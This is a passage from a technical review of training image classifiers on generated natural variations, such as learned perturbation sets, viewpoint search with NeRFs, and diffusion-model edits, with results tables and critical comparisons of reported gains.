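Robey and colleagues report improvements of up to 30 points, but the largest one over ordinary training is 26.1 points, for brightness. The AugMix results are not a reliable comparison, because on three corruptions AugMix scored below the 2% expected from random guessing among 50 classes. Something probably went wrong in its training or testing, although it still beat MDA on fog.

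The ordinary network's training included no corrupted images, while MDA's indirectly used corrupted images of ten classes, so part of the gain may come from this extra information. Adding those images to the ordinary network's training would have been a useful control, although their classes differ from the ones in the test.

Two models of variation can also work in sequence. With one adding fog and the other changing the contrast, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 23.2%. With brightness and snow together, it rose from 53.3% to 58.3%. Oddly, the ordinary network did much better on this second combination than on brightness or snow alone in the previous table. The two experiments presumably used different classes or corruption strengths, so their figures are not comparable.

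### Reusing a model of variation on other data

A model of snow is more useful if it also works on pictures unlike those it learned from. Robey and colleagues trained G on one dataset and used it to train classifiers on another. A brightness model trained on German traffic signs raised accuracy on dark CURE-TSR signs from 47.6% to 73.0%. A model trained to change the background of handwritten digits from blue to red raised accuracy on Japanese characters with red backgrounds from 47.9% to 89.3%.

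Transfer from less similar images worked less well. A snow model learned from ImageNet photographs raised accuracy on snowy traffic signs from 52.0% to 62.2%, while one learned from the traffic signs themselves raised it to 74.5%. The transferred model therefore gave a little under half of the benefit, but it is still useful if nobody has pictures of the signs in snow.

### Learning a perturbation set from pairs

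*Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses more informative data, in which each image x is paired with an altered version x̃. The pairs show directly what changes and what stays the same, so they also help to identify the factors of a latent code.

A conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks, learns the variation. The encoder takes the original image x and the changed image x̃ and outputs a code for the difference between them. The decoder, g, takes x and this code and reproduces x̃. The prior takes only x and predicts which codes are likely, by giving a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each number in the code. Training rewards accurate reproductions and penalises differences between the encoder's codes and the prior's predictions. Because the decoder receives the original image, the code only has to represent the change.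 The method therefore avoids both inversion and the blurriness that autoencoders are known for.

The perturbation set consists of all the images that the decoder produces from a ball of codes around the prior's mean:

S(x) = { g(μ(x) + σ(x) · u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }

Wong and Kolter encode held-out pairs and set ε to the largest distance from the mean. The ball then contains the code of every change in those pairs. Adversarial training works as usual, except that the gradient steps change u.

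They measure the quality of the set in two ways. The approximation error is the squared difference between x̃ and the closest image in the set:

min over ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε of ‖ g(μ(x) + σ(x) · u, x) − x̃ ‖²

A low approximation error means the set contains something close to the real change. The expected approximation error replaces the minimum with an average over random codes in the ball. If this average is low, random draws tend to resemble real changes, so they suit data augmentation. Wong and Kolter prove that both errors are small if the autoencoder has met its training objective well enough.

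Neither measure limits the worst image in the set. The average error over the ball can be tiny even if a few codes produce terrible images, and an adversarial search is likely to find those codes. In the experiments on image corruptions, the average squared error per pixel value was 0.005 for the closest image, 0.029 for a random one and 0.17 for the most distant one that a search found. A large distance is not necessarily a fault, since a set that includes both fog and blur must contain images far from any particular foggy one, but someone still has to look at the images to check the labels.

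### Corruptions and lighting

Wong and Kolter learned one set from 12 corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, including blur, fog and snow, all at the highest strength. They tested networks on the real corruptions, on three kinds absent from training, and on images found by searching the learned set. The search used radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which cover a quarter, half and three quarters of the encoded corruptions, respectively.

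| Training | Unmodified | Known corruptions | New corruptions | Search, 2.7 | Search, 3.9 | Search, 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random images from the set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Searched images from the set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
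| Norm-bounded (ℓ∞) | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

At a radius of 3.9, adversarial training reached 66% robust accuracy and data augmentation with real corrupted images reached 37.2%, a gap of 29 points. At a radius of 10.2, they reached 55.6% and 17.8%, a gap of 38 points. Wong and Kolter describe the result as 66% against 17.8%, which compares accuracies at different radii.

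Training on random images from the learned set also helped on corruptions not chosen adversarially. It gave higher accuracy than training on the real corrupted images, by 2.8 points on the known corruptions and 4.6 on the new ones, and almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on unmodified images. One likely reason is that the real images were all corrupted at full strength, while the learned set includes milder and intermediate versions.

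Choosing training images by search rather than at random changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points on unmodified and ordinarily corrupted images. It had an advantage only when a search also chose the test images, of 3.5 and 2.8 points at the two smaller radii and 12.2 points at the largest. Norm-bounded training again did surprisingly well on those test images, beating training on the real corruptions by 13 to 18 points at the two smaller radii. This suggests that the latent search partly exploits the same weaknesses as a pixel search.

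For lighting, Wong and Kolter used a collection of about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. No condition counts as the original, so they trained the autoencoder on random pairs of photos of the same scene. The task was to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic.

| Training | New scenes, real lighting | Search, radius 7.35 | Search, radius 17 |
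|---|---|---|---|
| One lighting condition | 37.2% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| All 25 real conditions | 45.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Random images from the set | 41.5% | 35.5% | 24.7% |
| Searched images from the set | 41.7% | 39.4% | 35.4% |

Adversarial training was the most robust under the search, but training on the real photographs was 3.5 points better under real lighting. When photographs of every scene under many conditions already exist, a model of the lighting seems to add little for ordinary use. The largest radius may also be too large. In Wong and Kolter's examples, dark shadows begin to hide the objects, so the correct material may no longer be recognisable.

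A precisely defined set also permits guarantees. Randomised smoothing classifies many random variants of an image and returns the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, no change within a certain radius can alter that answer, though the majority is estimated, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Wong and Kolter used this method to certify 39.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 3.9 and, for lighting, 12.4% of pixels at a radius of 7.35. These guarantees cover changes the decoder can produce, which may differ from those in a real room.

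### Searching over camera positions

Viewpoint changes are harder to learn from flat images because a new angle reveals parts of an object that the original photograph does not show. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore search over camera positions around a 3D model. They use their method, Viewpoint-Invariant Adversarial Training (VIAT), to test whether adversarial training can handle pose, which AdvMix keeps fixed.

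VIAT represents each object with a neural radiance field (NeRF). This is a network that learns the colour and density at every point in space from pictures taken at known positions, and can then render the object from a new position. A viewpoint v consists of six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its location. Instead of one worst viewpoint per object, VIAT looks for a distribution p of difficult ones:

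min over θ of Σᵢ max over pᵢ { E over v from pᵢ [ L(f(R(v)), yᵢ) ] + λ H(pᵢ) }

R(v) is the rendered image, and H is the entropy, which is higher when a distribution is more spread out. Ruan and colleagues use distributions because differences between the NeRF and the real object matter less when training does not depend on a single view, and because varied views prevent the classifier from adapting to only a few angles. Each distribution combines 15 normal distributions, because difficult viewpoints form several separate regions.

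Training then works as follows:

1. For every object, move the distribution toward viewpoints with a high loss, in 50 rounds. Each round estimates the gradient from 100 random views, since backpropagating through the renderer would take too much memory.
2. Draw viewpoints and render them. Half the time, use the distribution of another object in the same class, because objects such as sofas tend to be difficult from the same angles.
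3. Train the classifier on a mixture of one rendered image to 32 ordinary ImageNet photographs.
4. Update the distribution of one random object per class for ten rounds, and return to step 2, for 60 passes in all.

The team created 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes, and kept one object in each class for testing. The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs and on difficult views of the test objects:

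| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, difficult views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, difficult views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Common views added | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Random views added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT raised accuracy on difficult views by 51 points for the ResNet and 54 for the vision transformer (ViT), with almost no effect on ordinary photographs. The search accounts for 26 and 16 of those points, judging by the results for random views, which is a much larger share than in the weather experiments. The test again uses the same kind of search as the training, but on objects the classifier had never seen.

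The mixture matters less. A version of VIAT with a single normal distribution per object reached 58.8% and 82.0% on the same views, about one point lower than with the mixture.

### From rendered objects to photographs

The gains were much smaller on real images. On video frames of shoes, cameras, mugs, chairs and computers, the ResNet's average accuracy over the five classes rose from 70.9% to 73.2%. On ObjectNet, a benchmark of photographs with unusual viewpoints, its accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%, while adding random views instead gave 36.0%. A 50-point gain was unlikely because photographers rarely choose the most confusing angle and ObjectNet's photographs also differ from ImageNet's in other ways. The training objects were also synthetic, with only nine in each class.

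Ruan and colleagues also created ImageNet-V+, a benchmark of 100,000 rendered images from difficult viewpoints. The best of 40 existing networks scored 29.4% on it, and a vision transformer trained with VIAT scored 75.5%. However, the benchmark appears to show the same 1,000 objects used in the training experiment, and VIAT training used nine tenths of them.

A longer version of the work, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), applies randomised smoothing to camera positions. The smoothed classifier averages its predictions over random positions near the given one, which guarantees that its answer stays the same if the camera moves less than a computed distance. This guarantee also depends on a 3D model, so it applies to rendered views of an object, not directly to photographs.

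VIAT takes a lot of computation. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects takes about 400 hours on a GPU. The paper's newer method avoids NeRFs by searching among existing images. Its dataset contains 4.6 million captioned images of nearly 100,000 objects from many angles. Slightly more than half are renderings of 3D models, and the rest are frames from real videos.

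They use these images to adjust CLIP, a widely used model that learns from captioned images to give a picture and its description similar codes. The inner step finds the views of an object whose codes differ most from the others, and the outer step brings those codes closer to the rest. Training changes only small components added to CLIP, which saves computation and helps preserve what CLIP has already learned.

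For three sizes of CLIP, average accuracy rose by 9.6, 10.2 and 8.9 points on viewpoint benchmarks but fell by 2.6, 1.4 and 0.2 points on benchmarks with other kinds of shift, such as sketches. The viewpoint benchmarks include ImageNet-V+, and the training images include the objects from the VIAT experiments, so some of the gain may come from objects the models saw in training. Even so, the results suggest that a large collection of varied views can replace much of the search over camera positions.

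### Perturbing the code without making an image

All the methods so far give the classifier an image. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* instead changes the latent code and uses it without turning it back into an image. The paper is about visual control, in which a program chooses actions from camera or screen images. An encoder turns each image into a latent code, and a policy chooses an action from that code.

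The researchers first measured how visual changes affect the code. They trained an encoder on a simple platform game with a fixed appearance. They then changed the background, added characters that resembled the player's, or altered the player's appearance, without changing the state of the game. The codes shifted mostly along directions in which they had already varied during training, and the ten leading directions accounted for nearly all of the shift.

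The method, LSP, therefore adds random noise to the codes along the leading directions during training, with more noise where the codes vary more. It needs neither a decoder nor examples of the new appearance. In tests on five games from Procgen, a set of video games with varied, automatically generated levels, LSP beat a pixel-altering method on four. It also matched or beat IBAC-SNI, an earlier method that injects noise, on four of the five. LSP also improved performance under new visual conditions in two simulated robot tasks, opening a door and lifting an object.

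Leaving out the decoder avoids the errors a generator can introduce, but then nobody can look at a perturbed example to check whether the right action has changed. In the platform game, only the player's position and the layout varied during training, so the leading directions must carry information that the policy needs.

Data in matched pairs could help separate this information from the visual appearance. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such pairs can identify the varying part of a code without a decoder, under certain assumptions about how the scene changes over time. As a set, the pairs must vary every nuisance direction. If the camera angle and the lighting always change together, for instance, the method may treat some combination of the two as part of the fixed content.

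## Diffusion models and text prompts as the source of variants

Robey and colleagues had to collect snowy pictures before they could train a classifier to handle snow. Text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion have learned from a vast range of captioned images, so a single model can add snow, replace a background or light a face with a street lamp. These models don't have StyleGAN's separate latent code for every layer, so a search for variants has to change something else.

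### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

Training starts by adding random noise to real images:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the image and ε is the noise. As the step t rises, αₜ falls from 1 to almost 0, so the last image is nearly pure noise. A network learns to predict ε from xₜ and, usually, a condition c that describes the image, such as a caption. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

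SDEdit and DDIM inversion are two common ways to edit an existing photograph. SDEdit adds only part of the noise and then removes it under a new condition. More noise allows a bigger change but loses more of the original. DDIM inversion runs a deterministic version of the sampling process backwards, from the photograph to noise. Running the process forward again with the same condition roughly reproduces the photograph, and using a different condition produces an edited one. Inversion takes one pass through the steps, whereas AdvMix needed 2,000 rounds of optimisation to invert a photograph.

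The condition replaces the nuisance code. It can be a text prompt, a list of attributes such as "smiling" and "male", or a vector that an encoder computes from the photograph. Unlike z⊥, it usually also describes whatever determines the label, so an edit has to change only one part of the condition.

A diffusion editor can also steer an image toward a particular classifier's mistakes by following that classifier's gradient at every step. But ordinary classifiers are unreliable on the noisy intermediate images, as Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. DiME, an earlier method, avoids this problem by estimating a clean image at every step, which takes about 1,800 steps per edited image.

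### Changing one direction of an encoder's vector

A much faster approach comes from Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*. Their method, DiDAE, edits the vector that CLIP computes for a face:

1. Encode the photograph with CLIP, which stays unchanged throughout, to get a vector z.
2. Use DDIM inversion, with z as the condition, to find a noise image. This holds details that z leaves out, such as texture.
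3. Write z as a sum of components along directions that are at right angles to one another.
4. Change one component.
5. Run the diffusion model forward from the same noise image with the new vector.

If attribute labels are available, DiDAE rotates CLIP's space so that its axes match the attributes as closely as possible. Otherwise it uses the directions in which the vectors vary most. Bender and Morik tried the second option on simple images of a small square against a plain background. It separated the square's brightness from the background's, but mixed horizontal and vertical position. This is the rotation problem that Locatello and colleagues described.

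The simplest edit reverses the sign of one component. A second kind of edit targets a specific classifier. It approximates the classifier by a linear score w·z, whose sign gives the class, and moves along direction vₖ just far enough to reverse that score:

z′ = z − (2 w·z / w·vₖ) vₖ

For example, suppose a classifier for blond hair gives a weight of 1 to a hair direction and 2 to a make-up direction, and a face has values of 1 and 0.5 along them. The face's score is 2. Lowering the make-up value from 0.5 to −1.5 changes the score to −2. If the person in the edited picture is still blond, the classifier was relying on make-up. With a make-up weight of only 0.1, negating the score would take a step of 21, which no real face would match. Bender and Morik suspect that some of their edits go beyond what the decoder can render.

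Because a formula gives the size of the step, the edit needs no gradients. On one A100 GPU, DiDAE made about 12 edited faces per second, compared with 1.25 for FastDiME (a faster version of DiME) and 0.02 for SCE (a gradient-based method). At these speeds, editing each of CelebA's 163,000 training photographs once would take under four hours with DiDAE and about 2,300 hours with SCE.

DiDAE's edits were less reliable than SCE's. For a ResNet-18 trained on hair colour, 42% of DiDAE's edits changed both the classifier's prediction and, according to a second classifier, the content of the image, compared with 92% of SCE's. DiDAE still produces far more usable images per hour.

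### Why guidance changes attributes nobody asked to change

A diffusion model that receives a list of attributes may respond only weakly when one of them changes. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, in which the network predicts the noise once with the condition and once without it (∅), and then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + ω · [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

A strength ω of 1 gives the ordinary prediction. Larger values weight images by p(c | x)^ω, where p(c | x) is the probability that image x fits the condition c. But c lists all the attributes, including those that should stay the same. Suppose an editor asks for a smile on a face labelled "young", and two candidate images show equal smiles. One has a 0.9 probability of looking young, the other 0.6. The model favours the first by 1.5 to 1 at a strength of 1, and by 3.4 to 1 at a strength of 3, so adding a smile also makes the person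 look younger.

Xia, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, divide the attributes into groups and give each group m its own strength:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + Σₘ ωₘ · [ε(c⁽ᵐ⁾) − ε(∅)]

where c⁽ᵐ⁾ contains only that group's attributes. The derivation assumes that the groups are independent of one another once the noisy image is known. No retraining is necessary if the model already encodes each attribute separately.

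To test this, they edited 1,000 faces from CelebA-HQ and measured how well a separate classifier recognised each attribute afterwards. They used AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random face with the attribute above a random one without it. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, relative to a strength of 1. "Separate" means a strength of 3 for the attribute being changed and 1.2 for the other two.

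| Attribute changed | Guidance | Smiling | Male | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | One strength of 3 | +12.3 | +3.0 | +11.7 |
| Smiling | Separate | +13.1 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Male | One strength of 3 | +11.6 | +7.4 | +10.4 |
| Male | Separate | +0.8 | +7.9 | −3.9 |
| Young | One strength of 3 | +11.0 | +4.2 | +15.4 |
| Young | Separate | −0.8 | −5.7 | +25.3 |

With one strength for everything, changing whether a face looked male affected its smile and apparent age even more than its apparent sex. Separate strengths removed most of these side effects and made the requested changes at least as strong, but they also introduced some errors in the opposite direction. After strong age edits, the classifier's recognition of sex fell by 5.7 points. Xia and colleagues treat a lower value as better for attributes that should stay the same, but this fall is an unwanted change too. At a strength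 of 2 for age, the fall was only 1.2 points, and the age edit was nearly as effective as with a single strength of 3.

Separate strengths had a similar benefit on chest X-rays. Changing the patient's sex raised the AUROC of the other attributes by an average of 10.7 points with a single strength of 3, and by 0.6 points with separate strengths. On mammograms, changing the density of the breast tissue with a single strength also added round skin markers, which separate strengths prevented.

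When an editor changes the apparent sex of a smiling face, strong overall guidance also makes the smile broader. Unlike label leakage, this exaggeration would leave a smile detector's labels correct, but faint smiles, which are the hardest cases, would become rare in the training set.

The method can hold an attribute steady only if somebody has labelled it. It is also slow, because each step takes three network evaluations instead of two and the experiments used 1,000 steps. One type of edit on 1,000 small face images took around seven hours. The experiments measured the quality of the edits but not the accuracy of classifiers trained on the edited images.

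### Adding images without consulting the classifier

The simplest way to train on a diffusion model's output is to add it to the training set, regardless of how well the current classifier performs on it. Researchers often test such methods on data with a known spurious correlation and report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and nuisance factor. In CelebA, for example, only 6% of blond people are men, so blond men tend to be the worst group for a hair-colour classifier.

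*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) looks for rare kinds of image without prior knowledge of the nuisance factor. It clusters the images in each class by their CLIP vectors and teaches Stable Diffusion a new word for each cluster. It then generates images, mostly from the small clusters, and trains the classifier on real and generated images together. Finally, it merges near-duplicate clusters and retrains only the classifier's last layer on a small generated set in which all clusters have equal weight.

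The tests used CelebA and two other collections. Waterbirds shows water birds and land birds on backgrounds that match the type of bird in 95% of the training images. In MetaShift, cats appear with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, but all the test animals are on shelves. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond hair | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
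| Ordinary | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Images from a generic prompt added | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Images from rare clusters added | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Last layer retrained on generated images | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| Full SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Best rival without group labels | 88.7% | 78.0% | 73.5% |

Images generated from the prompt "a photo of" followed by the class name made almost no difference or did harm, presumably because they repeated the usual combinations. Images from rare clusters helped by 4 to 6 points. Most of the improvement came from retraining the last layer. The same number of balanced real training images gave worst-group accuracies 5 to 11 points lower than generated ones, so balance alone does not explain the improvement.

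On CelebA, SAGE lowered average accuracy from 95.5% to 90.1%, a large loss if blond men are as rare in use as they are in the data. Methods that use group labels can also do better without generating images. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists one that reaches a worst-group accuracy of 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA.

A closely related approach edits existing photographs at random. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a method that cuts out the animal and uses a diffusion model to paint varied backgrounds around it. The method reached 92.5% on Waterbirds and 81.7% on MetaShift. It also trains the network to treat variants of a picture alike and ends with training on the worst group, so these scores do not measure the effect of the edits alone.

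### Choosing edits because the classifier fails on them

Adversarial training would instead select the edits that the current classifier gets wrong. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, or CFKD, the method in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* by Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), does this in rounds:

1. Edit each training image with SCE until the classifier changes its answer.
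2. Ask a "teacher", which can be a person or another network, whether the feature that defines the label has really changed.
3. If it has not, add the edited image to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier, and start again.

For example, if an attempt to make a blond woman "not blond" produces a blond man, the classifier was relying on sex. The search may change anything in the image, and the teacher serves the same purpose as AdvMix's fixed layers by detecting the edits that changed the label.

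Bender and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, each with one known shortcut. For the square images, the label is the brightness of the square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. For smiling faces, the shortcut is a copyright tag that the researchers pasted into the corner, and for blond hair, it is the person's sex. In Camelyon17, the label is whether a tissue slide shows cancer and the shortcut is the hospital that made the slide. For the images of rat ovarian follicles, the label is the stage of development and the shortcut is size. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of label and shortcut, a less strict measure than worst-group accuracy.

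| Training | Square | Smiling | Blond hair | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Random diffusion edits | 54.9% | 63.1% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Worst-group training | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
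| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

RR-ClArC penalises a network for reacting to the direction of a known shortcut. CFKD performed better than RR-ClArC on four datasets and worse on Camelyon17. The random edits came from the same diffusion model as CFKD's but made no difference on three datasets, so a good generator alone was not enough. This resembles the comparison between RandMix and AdvMix, except that CFKD also benefits from the teacher's knowledge.

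In the main tests, the teacher was a network trained on data without the artificial correlation, so it was already close to the robust classifier the method is supposed to produce. Bender and colleagues argue that the competing methods had the advantage because they received perfect group labels. It is hard to say which helps more. However, a human teacher also worked on the square images, and a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy.

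The quality of the edits mattered just as much, since searching for the classifier's mistakes helps only if the search finds meaningful changes. On Camelyon17, CFKD reached 78.7% with SCE's edits but only 50.8% with FastDiME's and 48.4% with DiME's, both below the original classifier's 55.3%.

DiDAE's faster edits gave nearly the same benefit as SCE's. Bender and Morik used them to retrain a ResNet-18, which reached 91.9% on the square images and 78.3% on blond hair. One of their tables gives the starting accuracy for blond hair as 74.3%, but the improvement reported in another implies about 72.7%. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups reached 77.5%, or eight fewer correct images in a test set of 1,000. The gain was clearer for a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors. Training on edited images raised its accuracy on blond hair from 55.0% to 72.3%, while deleting the shortcut's direction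 from the vectors raised it to 66.8%.

### Searching for a prompt

Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, search the text prompt. Words are discrete, so they use gradients to adjust the numerical codes of a few made-up words, w, until Stable Diffusion produces images on which the classifier has a high loss:

max over w of E [ L(f(g(y, w)), y) ]

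The generator g receives the label in a form that should keep the label correct for the images generated during the search. For animals, g keeps the pixels of the real animal and generates only the surroundings. For depth estimation, where a network predicts how far away each pixel is, g generates a new scene that matches a given depth map.

The search still produced images that got past these safeguards. In wildlife photographs, it added an elephant next to a giraffe, so "giraffe" was no longer clearly the right label. For that dataset, the team searched instead for images that made the classifier uncertain. For depth estimation, they stopped the search early or started from a partly noised version of the real photograph.

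Images that fooled the classifier were not always useful. In the Waterbirds experiment, every training bird appeared on its usual background. The prompts found by the search alone produced images in strange styles, which the classifier got wrong but which looked nothing like the test photographs. The team then added a second term that pulls the images toward a description of the target conditions or toward about 100 unlabelled photographs of them. With this term, the search found water birds on land and land birds on water, and training needed fewer generated images than with the other prompts. A text-to-image model can produce so many kinds of unusual image that the worst case may be irrelevant. AdvMix has less of this problem because its nuisance code can change little besides the colours and fine texture of a face.

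### Pixel attacks made with a diffusion model

Some methods use a diffusion model to make an image that fools a classifier while still looking like the original. *TRAIL* (2025) describes one that adjusts the diffusion model's weights for each image, so that the result also fools classifiers other than the one it was made with. The method is designed to attack classifiers, and it tries to hide its changes to the image, whereas natural variation changes an image visibly.

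Oueslati and colleagues point out that searching for the smallest edit that changes a prediction has the same form as an ordinary adversarial attack, and can produce invisible noise unless something keeps the changes meaningful. This may explain the weaker editors' failures. In Bender and Morik's tests on hair colour, only 12% of FastDiME's edits changed both the prediction and the content.

Huang and colleagues also train their networks on diffusion images, but they still search for adversarial examples within a norm bound. As this kind of training continues, networks tend to become less robust on new images even though the training loss keeps falling, and the added diffusion images help counter this. Prompt searches can also be used only for testing, as in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026).

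Of these methods, CFKD and the prompt search come closest to adversarial training on natural variation, because both search for the classifier's mistakes and then train on them. But they search against a finished classifier and retrain afterwards, whereas AdvMix searches again for every batch as the weights change. Christensen and colleagues' results with APT suggest that this difference could matter, since images made once against the original network hardly improved its robustness. CFKD partly addresses this by repeating its search and retraining in rounds.

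### Medical images

Shortcuts are a serious problem in medicine, where a model can guess the diagnosis from the scanner or the hospital. CFKD's results on tissue slides are encouraging, although the benefit was smaller when the starting model was stronger. For a linear classifier using features from UNI, a large model trained on pathology images, CFKD raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.6% to 75.2%, compared with 73.6% for retraining on balanced groups.

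Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, found that images from their generator, RadCF, can reveal and reduce a medical classifier's reliance on a shortcut. RadCF uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and can change the direction from which an X-ray was taken, the patient's age or sex, or the presence of fluid around the lungs. When it changed the direction of the X-ray, a separate classifier recognised the new direction in 99.6% of cases but the original fluid status in only 72.6%. Some of those errors are the classifier's own, but in others the edit may have hidden or added signs of disease.

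On skin lesions, where hair and gel bubbles act as shortcuts, Luo and colleagues report an AUROC of 57.8% for SAGE, compared with 38.9% for ordinary training with standard augmentation. Guessing would give 50%, so SAGE undid the reliance on the shortcut but did not produce a useful classifier. The best competing method scored 55.1%, and its gap from SAGE is smaller than the variation between runs.

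The result for mammograms is close to null. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (Garcia, Mourão and colleagues, 2026) paints healthy tissue over 1,410 annotated lesions and adds the edited images to the training data as healthy examples. This is the reverse of AdvMix because it changes the part of the image that determines the label and keeps the rest. In principle, it should train the classifier to rely on the lesion.

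| Classifier | AUROC before | AUROC after | Cancers and other findings detected at 80% specificity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 80.3% | 80.2% | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| ViT | 77.8% | 78.4% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Mammo-CLIP | 84.6% | 84.8% | 73.7% | 74.7% |
| FPN-MIL | 84.1% | 84.0% | 73.2% | 74.5% |

Garcia and colleagues emphasise that all four classifiers detected more abnormal mammograms. At its own threshold, ConvNeXt's detection rate rose by 4.6 points, but the share of healthy images it correctly cleared fell by 4.4. This was mostly because it labelled more images abnormal overall, possibly because the team gave abnormal images more weight after adding the healthy ones. With specificity fixed, the gains in detection were about one point. The experiment did not test whether the classifiers relied less on shortcuts.

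### Compared with searching a GAN

| | AdvMix with StyleGAN | Prompt search | DiDAE | Separate guidance strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can change | Colours and fine texture | Almost anything around the object | Directions in CLIP's vector | Labelled attributes |
| What protects the label | Fixed early layers | Fixed pixels or depth map | A teacher, or labelled directions | A low strength for the label's attribute |
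| How the search works | Gradients through one pass of the generator | Gradients through the denoising steps | A formula | No search yet |

Diffusion models cover far more kinds of change than a StyleGAN trained on faces, and people can describe the change they want in a text prompt. But diffusion models have no built-in separation between shape and colour. Every method in the table except AdvMix needs a mask, attribute labels or a teacher to keep the label correct. AdvMix doesn't need these only because someone has decided that the late layers are irrelevant to the task.

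Gradients are harder to obtain from a diffusion model than from a single-pass generator, because they have to pass through many denoising steps. DiDAE avoids this difficulty, but its formula treats the classifier as a linear function of CLIP's vector, so it can miss weaknesses that a gradient search would find.

GANs no longer have a clear speed advantage over diffusion models. AdvMix's search makes 41 variants of every CelebA training photograph in each of 20 passes. At 12 faces per second, including inversion, DiDAE would take about 3,100 hours to make that many on one processor. Abdal and colleagues' optimisation ran at about 12 gradient steps per second through StyleGAN, and at that rate AdvMix's 35 gradients per example would take about 2,700 hours. The hardware differed, so these estimates are only roughly comparable. But AdvMix also needs an estimated 15,000 hours to invert the photographs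 first.

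## Whether the gains reach real photographs

Training on generated variants is meant to make a classifier work better on photographs taken under new conditions. Most of the gains so far were measured on easier tests, which use images from the same collection as the training set or from the generator that made the variants. The table lists four kinds of test image in order of increasing independence from the training data.

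| Test images | Example | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Variants from the training generator | AdvMix's search on CelebA faces | Changes the generator renders badly or never produces |
| Variants from another generator | NatADiff's diffusion images | Differences between generated and real images |
| Simulated corruptions of photographs | ImageNet-C | Changes for which nobody has written a formula |
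| New photographs | ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, WILDS | Conditions the photographers did not meet |

ImageNetV2 is a second test set for ImageNet. Its makers collected new images by a procedure similar to the original one, as *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) explains. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. WILDS is a group of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or satellite images of a new country.

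A classifier can pass one of these tests and fail the next because it has adapted to one generator's images. If a snow generator always produces flakes of about the same size, the classifier can learn to ignore those flakes and still fail in real snow, which also hides edges and dulls colours. New photographs also differ from the old ones in many ways at once. Suppose these differences lower accuracy by 12 points, lighting accounts for 3 of those points, and the generator can reproduce two thirds of the lighting changes. Even a classifier that handled every generated variant perfectly would recover only 2 points.

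### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

Higher accuracy on new photographs does not always mean more robustness, because a classifier that is better in general will usually do better on them too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore introduced a measure called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

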